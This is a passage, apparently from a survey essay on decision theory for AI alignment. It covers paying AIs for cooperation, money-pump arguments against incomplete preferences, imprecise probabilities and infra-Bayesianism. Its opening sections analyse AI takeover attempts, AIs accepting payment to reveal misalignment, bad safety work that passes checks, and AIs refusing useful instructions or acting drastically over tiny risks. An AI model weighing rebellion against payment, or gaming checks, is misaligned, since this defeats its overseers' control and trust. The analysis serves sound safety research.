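If small payments can buy an AI's cooperation, outsiders might buy it too. Forethought answers that the AI will care more about whether it gets paid than about how much. If it thinks its developer is 51 per cent likely to pay and an outsider 50 per cent, no offer from the outsider is large enough to win it over. The AI might reasonably suspect that a stranger's offer is a test, whereas a developer can build a record of paying. But if the AI puts the outsider at 52 per cent, it will prefer about 395 dollars from the outsider to any sum the developer could offer. The defence therefore depends on the developer's reputation, and a developer that loses it can't compensate by offering more.

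The proposal may also just postpone rebellion. An AI that expects payment with a probability of 90 per cent has no reason to cooperate once its chance of taking over is well above that. Forethought accepts this and hopes that weaker AIs will first reveal their misalignment for a fee and help to make their successors safe. However, delay could deprive the public of a warning. A reckless AI might try to take over early and fail, which would probably alarm people more than a laboratory's report that a model had accepted a deal. I still think it would be unwise to rely on such failures, since an attempt that gets far enough to convince people might also succeed.

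A more serious difficulty is that some work is hard to check. A developer who can't tell good safety research from bad can't pay more for the good. Forethought suggests auditing parts of the work in depth, having another AI criticise it, or paying years later, when people can judge it better. At a 10 per cent discount rate, delaying payment by five years raises the 394-dollar offer to about 633 dollars.

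These methods work only if good work is the surest way to get either payment or power. Suppose that good work rules out rebellion and earns payment with a probability of 0.8, while bad work keeps a 50 per cent chance of successful rebellion. If that rebellion fails, the developer still pays for the bad work half the time. The AI then does good work for about 240 dollars, because

$$0.8\,u(x) > 0.5+0.25\,u(x)$$

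once $u(x)$ is above about 0.91. But if bad work passes 70 per cent of the time, the right-hand side becomes $0.5+0.35\,u(x)$, and no payment is enough. Risk aversion makes good work cheaper to buy, but developers still need fairly reliable checks.

The utility function also has no lower limit, so an AI that uses it will give up a great deal to avoid even unlikely catastrophes. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. This AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared about human welfare in this way might refuse useful instructions because of tiny risks, or take drastic action to prevent them. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this attitude to risk with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints, but thinks it suits AIs whose main aim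 is to follow instructions within limits.

Finally, a capable AI might think about its preference for a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars over a 50 per cent chance of almost everything, and reject it. Forethought replies that the preference may look unwise but isn't inconsistent. Because the AI obeys the axioms, nobody can use the standard money pumps against it, whereas an AI that follows a rank-dependent rule lacks this protection. How much this favours the proposal depends on whether agents that violate the axioms would really be exploited this way.

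## Whether an agent that breaks the axioms can be exploited

Someone who doubts an axiom will probably not be persuaded by the fact that others find it obvious, but she might be if violating it leaves her worse off by her own standards. Philosophers try to show that it does with money pumps, which are sequences of offers that leave an agent, sometimes after paying, with something worse than it could have had for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) builds one against violations of each von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom, though he grants that the one for continuity is only almost a money pump.

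His first example is a job offer in 1955. A candidate prefers a full professorship at 5,000 dollars ($A$) to an associate professorship at 5,500 ($B$), and prefers $B$ to an assistant professorship at 6,000 ($C$), because the small rises in pay don't make up for the lost prestige. But she prefers $C$ to $A$, because it pays a lot more. She starts with $A$ and pays the dean 20 dollars each time to switch to $C$, then to $B$, then back to $A$, so she has lost 60 dollars and holds the same offer as before.

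This works only if she doesn't foresee the later offers. Suppose she knows them all in advance and only the last swap costs money, leaving her with $A^-$, the same job minus a fee. She can use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last step and reasoning back from there. At the last step she would swap $B$ for $A^-$, so taking $B$ at the second step would leave her with $A^-$. She prefers $C$ to $A^-$, so she accepts $C$, stops there and pays nothing.

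Gustafsson gets around this by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let her pay a fee to keep $A$ and end the trading. If she refuses, he offers $B$ for $A$, and if she refuses that too, $C$ for $A$. She would accept $C$ at the last step, so the second step would be a choice between $B$ and $C$, and she would take $B$. This time her foresight leads her to pay the fee, because she sees that the first step is a choice between $A^-$ and $B$, although she could have kept $A$ without paying by refusing every offer.

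### What the arguments assume

Each argument ends with a deduction, but its premises about rational choice have to be assumed. The arguments assume that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could keep for free, and that it is worth paying at least some tiny amount for something you strictly prefer. They also assume that the agent uses backward induction and trusts its later self to choose rationally, as long as it has made no irrational choice so far. Another premise, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that what the agent may rationally choose at any point depends only on the options still open. The last premise is that preferences are irrational if they would lead to irrational conduct in any possible situation, however unlikely. Philosophers may accept this, but engineers will want to know how often such situations arise.

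Some axioms need more than this.

| Axiom | Further premises in Gustafsson's argument |
|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | None |
| Completeness | A gap in the agent's preferences survives a slight worsening of either option; an irrational sequence of choices contains an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are already irrational; what the agent in fact does later cannot affect whether a choice is rational now |
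| Transitivity | Completeness, and a principle about how worsening an option breaks ties, or else a dominance principle for gambles |
| Independence, weak form (mixing never reverses a strict preference) | None |
| Independence, the form the theorem needs | Completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle |
| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity and independence; it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in probability |

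The continuity argument applies to the assistant from the first section that must never delete a user's files, whatever the benefit. It would pay a dollar to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of deleting them, or even a chance a million times smaller. A trader could collect the dollar and almost never have to deliver anything. But the assistant gets the lower chance of deletion it wants, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss.

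Completeness matters most because three other entries in the table depend on it. An agent that can defend having incomplete preferences also avoids Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the stronger form of independence.

### Two sequences of swaps

We can use the mortgage answers to test whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. The assistant has no preference between the summary, $B=(4,9)$, and any of three versions of the long answer: the original $A=(10,2)$, the improved $A^+=(11,3)$, and the slightly worse $A^-=(9,1)$.

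In the single-souring pump, the assistant holds $A$ and may swap it for $B$. If it does, it may then swap $B$ for $A^-$. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but making both leaves it with something worse than it started with. The single-sweetening pump is the same except that the second swap is for $A^+$. Here keeping $A$ is the mistake, because the assistant misses $A^+$, an answer it prefers.

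Simple policies fail at least one of these tests. An assistant that always accepts a swap between incomparable options gets $A^+$ in the second sequence but always ends with $A^-$ in the first. One that swaps only for something better avoids $A^-$ in the first sequence but never gets $A^+$ in the second. One that decides at random whether to swap can end with $A^-$ in the first and can miss $A^+$ in the second.

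The souring pump isn't very attractive to a trader, because the assistant may well stop at $B$, and then the trader has only exchanged one answer for another. The assistant can also protect itself by looking ahead. Giving up $A$ might lead to $A^-$, which is worse, and can't lead to anything better, so the assistant should keep $A$. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution, and then uses that requirement to build a pump that does force the assistant to lose.

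This requires two more answers, $A^{--}=(8,0)$ and $B^-=(3,8)$. The assistant starts with $A$ and gets four offers in turn, for $A^-$, $A^{--}$, $B$ and $B^-$. Accepting any of them ends the sequence. We can work backwards as before.

1. At the last offer the assistant might keep $A$ or take $B^-$, since it ranks neither above the other.
2. Refusing $B$ at the third offer could therefore lead to $B^-$, which is worse than $B$, and couldn't lead to anything better than $B$. The cautious choice is $B$.
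3. At the second offer it is really choosing between $A^{--}$ and $B$, and it might take either.
4. Refusing $A^-$ at the first offer could therefore lead to $A^{--}$, which is worse, or to $B$, which is no better. The cautious choice is $A^-$.

So the assistant accepts $A^-$ straight away, although refusing all four offers would have left it with $A$.

### Remembering what one turned down

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a defence in which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the souring pump, an assistant that has given up $A$ for $B$ will then refuse $A^-$ and keep $B$. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Thornley's rule as a reply to Gustafsson.

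Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the policy did. The agent has turned down some option $X$ and must now choose between $Y$, which is worse than $X$, and $Z$, which is worse than $Y$. The policy forbids $Y$ and leaves only $Z$. But by transitivity $Z$ is also worse than $X$, so turning down $X$ could only lead to something worse, and an agent that knew this would have taken $X$.

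The policy doesn't help with the sweetening pump, because an assistant that keeps $A$ has not accepted anything worse than an option it refused. Thornley's fuller version, the Caprice Rule, therefore looks ahead as well. The agent compares whole sequences of choices and drops any sequence if another available one is at least as good under every utility function and better under at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the remaining sequences and follows the one it picked.

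| Policy | Offers of $B$, then $A^-$ | Offers of $B$, then $A^+$ | Gustafsson's four offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random between incomparable options | $A$, $B$ or $A^-$ | $A$, $B$ or $A^+$ | $A$, $B$ or $B^-$ |
| Always accept an incomparable option | $A^-$ | $A^+$ | $B$ |
| Swap only for something better | $A$ | $A$ | $A$ |
| Cautious backward induction | $A$ | $B$ or $A^+$ | $A^-$ |
| Caprice Rule | $A$ or $B$ | $B$ or $A^+$ | $A$ or $B$ |

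Only the Caprice Rule never leaves the assistant with something worse than it could have had.

Gustafsson would object that the rule violates decision-tree separability. Once the assistant has given up $A$, it can't get it back, so having once had $A$ should not affect its choice. If it had never had $A$ and someone offered it $B$ and $A^-$, it could take either. He would see no reason to treat the same two answers differently because of an option that is no longer available.

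Gustafsson's argument has some force as a challenge to a theory of rationality, but it is much weaker as a prediction about machines. The rule only settles choices between options that the agent doesn't rank, so the agent's preferences give it no reason to drop the rule, and a program can easily store a list of what it has refused. If separability is true, the argument would show that such a program isn't ideally rational, but not that anyone could take its money.

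### Whether there are coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often gone further than Gustafsson and claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in no way. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this and concluded that none of them proves it.

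The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about exploitation. Dutch book theorems show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they restrict only beliefs, not preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closest. We list the circumstances an agent might be in and describe each policy by its utility in each one. By the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability. The proof is geometric, like that of the multi-utility theorem. The utilities of an undominated policy form a point on the outer edge of the achievable set. A flat surface touches the edge at that point, and its tilt gives the probabilities.

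However, the theorem derives probabilities from utilities, and its proof assumes that each result already has a single utility number. Only an agent with complete and transitive preferences has such utilities.

One critic tried to repair the argument with money pumps. An agent whose preferences run in a circle can be charged a penny per swap. If it has no preference between two goods, they can be swapped in whichever direction keeps the pump going, since the agent won't object. Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cycles, which is less than transitivity requires, and that the second works only on an agent that ignores what it has already turned down. Another critic replied that Thornley's own agent needs several things in place of completeness: it must know what is coming, reason backwards and follow a special policy. That seems right, and it means an agent has to do some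 work to avoid dominated strategies whether or not its preferences are complete. But Thornley is right about the theorems. Nobody in this exchange produced one showing that an undominated agent maximises expected utility, unless the theorem assumed completeness or added a premise about how the agent handles gaps in its preferences.

### A contract between two pizza eaters

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Wentworth had earlier argued that such a committee does nothing wrong by leaving options unranked, but he retracts that claim here.

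In their example, the two of them are a committee choosing a pizza. David gives mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and John gives them 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy most and John likes it least. So John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

A simple case shows how this leaves them worse off. On half of all evenings they start with mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy. On the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. If both keep all their vetoes, they never swap, so they get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If each gives up one veto, they always swap, so they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time.

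| | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both give up a veto | 2.5 | 2 |

Both gain, so they have a reason to sign a contract before they know which evening it is. If evenings of the second kind were twice as common, David would lose too much anchovy if both vetoes were given up. They could then toss a coin to decide whether David gives up his veto, which keeps the total amount of anchovy unchanged and still replaces some mushroom with pepperoni.

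Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. They argue that such an agent can always improve its prospects by adding the missing preferences, with some randomising. An agent without this pattern already behaves like a utility maximiser. They conclude that undominated strategies imply utility maximisation and that incomplete preferences are unstable.

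Whether the vetoes are a mistake depends on how we compare gambles. The contract replaces mushroom with anchovy on a mushroom evening, and anchovy with pepperoni on an anchovy evening. In each case, the committee ranks neither pizza above the other, so the vetoes never produce a pizza that it considers worse than the contract would. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, set out two principles that give different answers here. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes, and so favours the contract. Under Statewise Maximality, an agent need not prefer one gamble to another if the other is sure not to turn out worse, so the vetoes are allowed. An agent that ranks gambles by a set of expected utilities can't defend the vetoes this way, because the contract raises both members' expected utility.

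Thornley accepts that the veto rule is bad but denies that it is the only rule available to an agent with gaps in its preferences. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows which offers might come will already rule out the vetoes, so it gains nothing by signing a contract. An agent that doesn't know about the later offers may miss something better, but since it never finds out, it has no reason to change its preferences.

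In the remaining case, someone who looks ahead chooses preferences for an agent that doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their set-up is odd because the committee members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they write the contract. They suggest that a designer or a training process might be the one looking ahead. Even then, completing the preferences helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose that in half of cases choosing $B$ over $A$ leads to $A^+$, and in the other half choosing $A$ over $B$ leads to $B^+$. An agent that can look ahead always gets the better option, but a short-sighted agent that chooses $A$ with probability $p$ misses it with probability $0.5p+0.5(1-p)$, which is 0.5 whatever $p$ is. If the first kind of case makes up 60 per cent of the total, a short-sighted agent that always chooses $B$ misses out in only 40 per cent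 of cases.

### Whether the gaps close over time

Petersen (2023) turned this defence into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never happens to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to choose.

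He doesn't assume transitivity, only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Gustafsson's argument for this condition is one of the few in his book that don't rely on completeness, so the two agree on it. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) proposed a choice rule for such agents called Strong Maximality. The agent eliminates every option that is worse than another, then every option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this until it can eliminate no more. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves at least one option exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent.

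Petersen adds a condition for choices over time: among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent must not choose one if another was strictly better earlier. He proves that an agent that follows this rule and uses backward induction is invulnerable, even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. Without the condition, an agent that uses backward induction with Strong Maximality can still miss a sure gain. But the condition depends on earlier options and so violates separability. Someone who accepts Gustafsson's premise can therefore grant Petersen's proofs and still deny that such an agent is rational.

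The rule might also gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences, a process Petersen calls trammelling. After giving up $A$ for $B$, the assistant will refuse $A^-$, just as if it preferred $B$ to $A^-$. If every choice adds a restriction like this, an agent that started with many gaps might end up acting like an ordinary maximiser, and designs that rely on the gaps would stop working.

Petersen replies that we shouldn't confuse what an agent does with what it had to do. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule stands five metres from both a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once it sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. When an agent knows what choices it may face, all of its later behaviour follows a plan it freely picked at the start. For agents that face options they had never considered, Petersen proves limits on how far the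 gaps in their preferences can close. No gaps close unless new options appear. Even then, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how far the gaps can close, and some sets of options always remain unranked.

Critics replied that this merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The pizza example lends their objection some support. The committee has four plans for its two kinds of evening, and the Caprice Rule eliminates only the one in which both keep their vetoes. Each of the other three fits some complete ranking of the pizzas. For instance, always choosing anchovy fits a ranking with anchovy at the top. More generally, the geometry behind the complete class theorem implies that a plan maximises some weighted average of the utility functions if no other plan or mixture of plans is better. Someone who watches a single run can therefore always find a utility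 function that explains it.

The agent could still have acted on another plan, and another copy of it may do so. Petersen's rule is enough for a designer who needs the agent to be able to choose either plan at the start, but not for one who needs it to remain free to choose partway through a plan. The theorems don't help with that second need unless the options the agent originally chose between included the later choices.

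### Planning with squared probabilities

Violations of independence raise a harder problem, because the agent can reverse its preference between options it does rank. One example is the agent with risk-weighted utility and $r(p)=p^2$, which made the usual choices in Allais's lotteries. As before, nothing, 1 million and 5 million dollars have utilities 0, 1 and 2.

With probability 0.89 the agent gets a million. With probability 0.11 it gets a choice between a million for certain and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing. If it plans to take the million, it is certain to get a million, which is worth 1. If it plans to gamble, it faces Allais's lottery, which has a 1 per cent chance of nothing and is worth 0.9901. So it plans to take the million.

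But if the choice arrives, the 89 per cent chance is gone. The gamble is then worth $2\times(10/11)^2\approx 1.65$ and the sure million is worth 1, so the agent now wants to gamble. The agent is dynamically inconsistent, because it no longer wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities prefers the gamble at both times.

Suppose that before anything happens, someone offers to remove the gamble for 5,000 dollars. The agent's response depends on how it handles a series of choices.

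- A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it will ever make.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices by backward induction and picks the best result it can expect to reach.
- A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would now prefer to do something else.

| Style of choice | Pays 5,000 dollars? | If the choice arrives | Value of the result, judged at the start |
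|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | No | Gambles | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | The gamble is gone | 0.995 |
| Resolute | No | Takes the million | 1 |

(The middle value assumes that utility rises in proportion to money up to a million. On that assumption, the sophisticated agent would pay any fee below 9,900 dollars.)

The sophisticated agent pays to get a million for certain, although it could have had the same million for free by declining the offer and then the gamble. This has the same structure as Gustafsson's pump for the weak form of independence. The pump relies on neither completeness nor transitivity, so it is one of his strongest arguments. He adds a dominance principle to build a similar pump against people who make the usual choices on Ellsberg's urn.

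One might reply that the agent is sensible to pay, because it knows it can't trust itself later. Gustafsson agrees that the payment makes sense given the agent's preferences, but he criticises those preferences because they are the reason it can't trust itself.

Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice, which would solve the problem, and rejects them all. If the agent sticks to its plan while preferring the gamble, it acts against its own preference at the moment of choice. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it gives up the preferences it was supposed to be defending. If adopting the plan makes the gamble impossible, then the agent had an option that wasn't in the original problem, and a trader could attach a price to that option too. And if the agent cares about keeping to its plans for their own sake, Gustafsson asks why it should, once the reasons for the plan are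 gone.

The first objection affects agents that violate independence differently from those that violate completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences that follows its plan only chooses between options it doesn't rank. The squaring agent must turn down a gamble it values at 1.65 to take the million, which it values at 1. A developer could program a machine to do that, and nobody could then extract the fee. But the machine would need a way to make its earlier judgement override its present one, and it would take the gamble if someone offered the same two options without the history.

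Agents with incomplete preferences also have their own reason to doubt independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) considers the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. For instance, in our earlier example, a coin toss between the improved long answer and the summary was better for both readers, on average, than the medium-length answer, although the assistant preferred neither of the two answers to the medium-length one. An assistant that accepts the principle would leave the toss and the medium-length answer unranked. That gap isn't enough for Gustafsson's pump, which works only if mixing reverses a strict preference.

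### Two bets and a sure gain

The philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets to argue against sets of probabilities. Let $H$ be any claim about which the evidence is vague. The first bet loses 10 dollars if $H$ is true and wins 15 if it is false. The second wins 15 if $H$ is true and loses 10 if it is false. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered the first bet and, immediately afterwards, the second. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars.

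If utility is proportional to money, the first bet has an expected value of $15-25p$ dollars, which is positive when $p$ is below 0.6. The second has an expected value of $25p-10$ dollars, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so an agent with a single probability takes at least one bet. But suppose the agent's credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value could then be as low as −5 dollars for the first bet and −7.50 dollars for the second. If the agent judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value, it refuses both and misses the sure 5 dollars it would gain by taking them together.

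An agent that uses maxmin avoids this if it looks ahead. If it takes the first bet, it will also take the second, because the first alone could be worth as little as −5 dollars, while the two together guarantee 5. If it refuses the first, it will refuse the second too and end with nothing. The first decision is therefore between 5 dollars and nothing, so the agent takes both bets.

The unanimity rule is more vulnerable. It lets the agent refuse the first bet, because taking only the second would be better if $p$ were high enough. It then lets the agent refuse the second, because that bet is bad if $p$ is low. The agent has followed its rule but ends with 0 when it could have had 5. This is the same problem as in the souring pump, and the same defence is available. An agent that compares whole plans will never refuse both bets, so it will take the second if it has refused the first. *Beyond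 Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that Bradley and Steele defended imprecise probabilities with a similar argument in 2014.

Elga's side can repeat the complaint about separability. An agent offered only the second bet could refuse it, and having refused the first doesn't change what the agent might win or lose on the second. The reply is again that the set of probabilities permits either choice and the agent's earlier plan settles which one to make.

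An agent that misses a gain by refusing two bets also isn't being exploited, since nobody profits from the refusal. Gustafsson avoids treating a missed gain as a sign of irrationality, because every agent would then count as irrational. He imagines an endless series of offers, each adding a little money, where an agent that accepts all of them must give everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever the agent stops, it could have had more by accepting one more offer, so even a perfect maximiser of expected utility has to give up a sure benefit.

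An agent with a single probability can also miss the guaranteed 5 dollars. If it settles on a probability of 0.3 for $H$, it takes the first bet, which it values at 7.50 dollars, and turns down the second, which it values at −2.50 dollars. It then loses 10 dollars if $H$ is true. That risk was reasonable if the evidence supported 0.3. But if the agent chose 0.3 only because it needed some number, it gave up a certain gain for a bet it knew very little about.

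## Updating and learning with sets of probabilities

An agent with a single distribution $P$ learns $E$ by conditioning on it, so its probability for $A$ becomes $P(A\mid E)=P(A\cap E)/P(E)$. An agent with a credal set can condition each distribution in the set this way, leaving out any that gave $E$ a probability of 0.

Suppose the assistant in the flight example puts the probability that the user means the nearer Friday between 0.5 and 0.7. Under maxmin it asks which Friday she means, because 0.5 is below its threshold of 0.75. Then the user adds that she wants to leave "as soon as possible", which she is four times as likely to say if she means the nearer Friday. This multiplies the odds by four under every distribution. The range becomes 0.8 to about 0.90, so the assistant books the flight.

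If the assistant had started with every probability strictly between 0 and 1, the remark would have left that range unchanged, since for any final probability there is an initial one that leads to it. Repeated observations don't always narrow the range either. Suppose we draw from Ellsberg's urn a hundred times, putting the ball back each time, and get black sixty times. A distribution that fixes the chance of black at 0.1 on every draw still gives 0.1 for the next one. If every distribution in the set fixes the chance of black in this way, conditioning leaves the range for black at 0 to 2/3. To learn from the draws, the agent must either put probabilities on the possible compositions of the urn or drop distributions that fit the data badly.

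### When evidence makes beliefs vaguer

Conditioning can also widen the range, an effect called dilation, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied in the 1990s. Take a fair coin and a claim $X$ about which the agent knows nothing, so that its probability $x$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The toss is independent of $X$. Someone who knows both results says only whether they match, meaning that the coin landed heads and $X$ is true, or it landed tails and $X$ is false. Then

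$$P(\text{match})=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{x/2}{1/2}=x.$$

The agent's probability for heads was exactly 1/2. After hearing "match" it is $x$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and after hearing "no match" it is $1-x$, which covers the same range.

Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads, and that utility is proportional to money. Under maxmin the ticket is worth 50 dollars before the agent hears the answer and nothing afterwards, whichever answer it hears. The agent would then sell the ticket for 1 dollar, although every distribution in its set initially gave keeping it an expected value of 50. If it foresaw this, it would pay up to 49 dollars not to hear the answer. An agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to pay to avoid free information, because it could always hear the answer and act as if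 it hadn't.

The wider range is still defensible as a description of belief. Once the agent learns that the results match, heads and $X$ are either both true or both false. The agent knew nothing about $X$, and a coin toss is no evidence about $X$, so it now knows nothing about whether the coin landed heads. An agent with a single distribution avoids this widening only because it had already assigned $X$ a precise probability.

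The two worst cases also come from different distributions. After "match", heads is least likely if $x=0$, and after "no match" if $x=1$. Under any one distribution, the later probabilities $x$ and $1-x$ average 1/2, as they should. Wheeler complains that some critics of imprecise probabilities rely on arguments that are valid only for precise ones. The objection that the agent should already adopt the vagueness it expects to have later seems to be such an argument. But the maxmin agent still sells its ticket for a dollar, so it needs a better way to choose after the evidence arrives.

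### Ellsberg's urn in two steps

The same thing can happen with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $100. If not, the agent chooses between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black.

Planning to choose black amounts to betting on black-or-yellow, and planning to choose red amounts to betting on red-or-yellow. Maxmin values these bets at 2/3 and 1/3, as before, so the agent plans to choose black. Now it learns that the ball is not yellow. With $b$ again the initial probability of black,

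$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+b},\qquad P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{b}{1/3+b}.$$

The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of black from 0 to 2/3. The lowest probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent switches to red. It therefore carries out a plan that it had valued at half as much as its original one. If it had foreseen the switch, it would have paid up to about 33 dollars to have the bet on red removed.

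If a yellow ball paid nothing, there would be no conflict, since the agent would plan to choose red and would still want red later. But whether or not yellow pays, the agent has the same credal set, gets the same evidence and faces the same two bets. Any updating rule that considers only these things leads to the same choice in both cases, whereas Ellsberg's usual choices require red when yellow pays nothing and black when it pays. We therefore have to give up one of the usual choices or let the agent's later choice depend on what a yellow ball would have paid.

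The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider took the first course in 2003 by restricting the credal set. Suppose the agent will learn which of the events $E_1,\dots,E_n$ has happened. The set $C$ is rectangular if, for any distributions $P,Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ in it, it also contains the distribution

$$R(A)=\sum_i P(E_i)\,Q_i(A\mid E_i).$$

In other words, we can take the probabilities of the announcements from one distribution and what follows each announcement from others. The overall worst case is then made up of the worst cases after each announcement:

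$$\min_{R\in C}E_R[f]=\min_{P\in C}\sum_iP(E_i)\,\min_{Q\in C}E_Q[f\mid E_i].$$

Planning ahead and choosing step by step therefore agree.

The urn's credal set is not rectangular. One of its distributions has no yellow balls, and another has no black ones, so every ball that isn't yellow is red. Combining the first distribution's probability of drawing a non-yellow ball with the second's probability that such a ball is red gives an urn in which every ball is red, which the agent knows is false. If we add all such combinations to the set, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. The lowest probability of black-or-yellow falls to 0, while that of red-or-yellow is still 1/3. The agent now plans to choose red and does so, but it no longer makes one of Ellsberg's choices or uses its knowledge that a third of the balls are red. In the coin example, adding the combinations allows the probability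 of heads to be anything from 0 to 1 before anyone has spoken.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. The original set for the urn would have been rectangular if the announcement had revealed whether the ball was red. Epstein and Schneider's condition suits problems in which the distribution at each step can vary regardless of what it was at earlier steps. It is a poor fit for the urn because one unknown number determines the chances of both yellow and black.

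The other repair keeps the original set and lets the update depend on the plan. For example, if the agent planned to choose black, it could condition only the distributions with $b$ between 1/3 and 2/3. Black then has a probability of at least 1/2 and red's may be as low as 1/3, so the agent still wants black. If a yellow ball had paid nothing and the agent had planned to choose red, it could condition only the distributions with $b$ below 1/3. The agent then carries out its plan in both cases, but its beliefs about a ball that is not yellow depend on what a yellow one would have paid. Gustafsson's separability premise rules this out, as it rules out resolute choice.

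### The motive for infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making with sets of probabilities. It has a plan-dependent update, but its motivation is different. The usual guarantees that a Bayesian agent will learn to act well assume realizability, which means that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment or something very close to it.

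An agent whose hypotheses are all false can become almost certain of one of them. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, and an agent considers only two hypotheses, that tosses are independent with a 0.4 chance of heads or that they are independent with a 0.7 chance. If it starts with equal confidence in both, then after 200 tosses it is more than 99.999 per cent sure of 0.4, and it does not detect the alternation however many tosses it sees.

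Adding hypotheses doesn't always solve the problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may itself lie outside it. So if Alice's strategy is in the class and Bob's learns to do well against the whole class, Alice's assumption about Bob may be false. The same difficulty arises whenever the environment contains agents about as complex as the learner.

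A partial hypothesis can be true even if it leaves much of the world undescribed. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the robot's movements and the objects it handles. The people in the house are harder to predict, and their behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them, so a hypothesis can specify only a set of distributions for what they do.

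### Scaled measures and the constant

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind and explain its components. The basic one is an affine measure, or a-measure. This is a pair $(\lambda\mu,c)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda\ge0$ is a scale and $c\ge0$ is a constant. It gives a payoff function $f$ the value

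$$\lambda E_\mu[f]+c.$$

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets some technical conditions, and the agent values a policy by the lowest value that any member gives it. An ordinary credal set is the special case where every a-measure has $\lambda=1$ and $c=0$. The agent can put prior weights on several infradistributions and average them, so it can learn which of several partial hypotheses to rely on without assigning weights to the members of each set.

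For the update, let $L$ be 1 on histories that fit the evidence and 0 on the others, and let $g$ be the payoff the agent would have received on histories that the evidence has ruled out. Each a-measure changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;c)\;\longmapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;c+\lambda E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

The new measure keeps the old probabilities of the remaining histories without dividing them by their total, so a distribution that gave the evidence a low probability gets a small measure. The agent adds the utility that the distribution expected from the ruled-out histories to the constant. It then shifts and rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1, which doesn't change how it ranks its options. If the set contains only one a-measure, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

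In the urn example, suppose the prize has utility 1 and a yellow ball would have paid it. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the measure gives red 1/3 and black $b$. The constant is $2/3-b$, the probability of yellow before the update.

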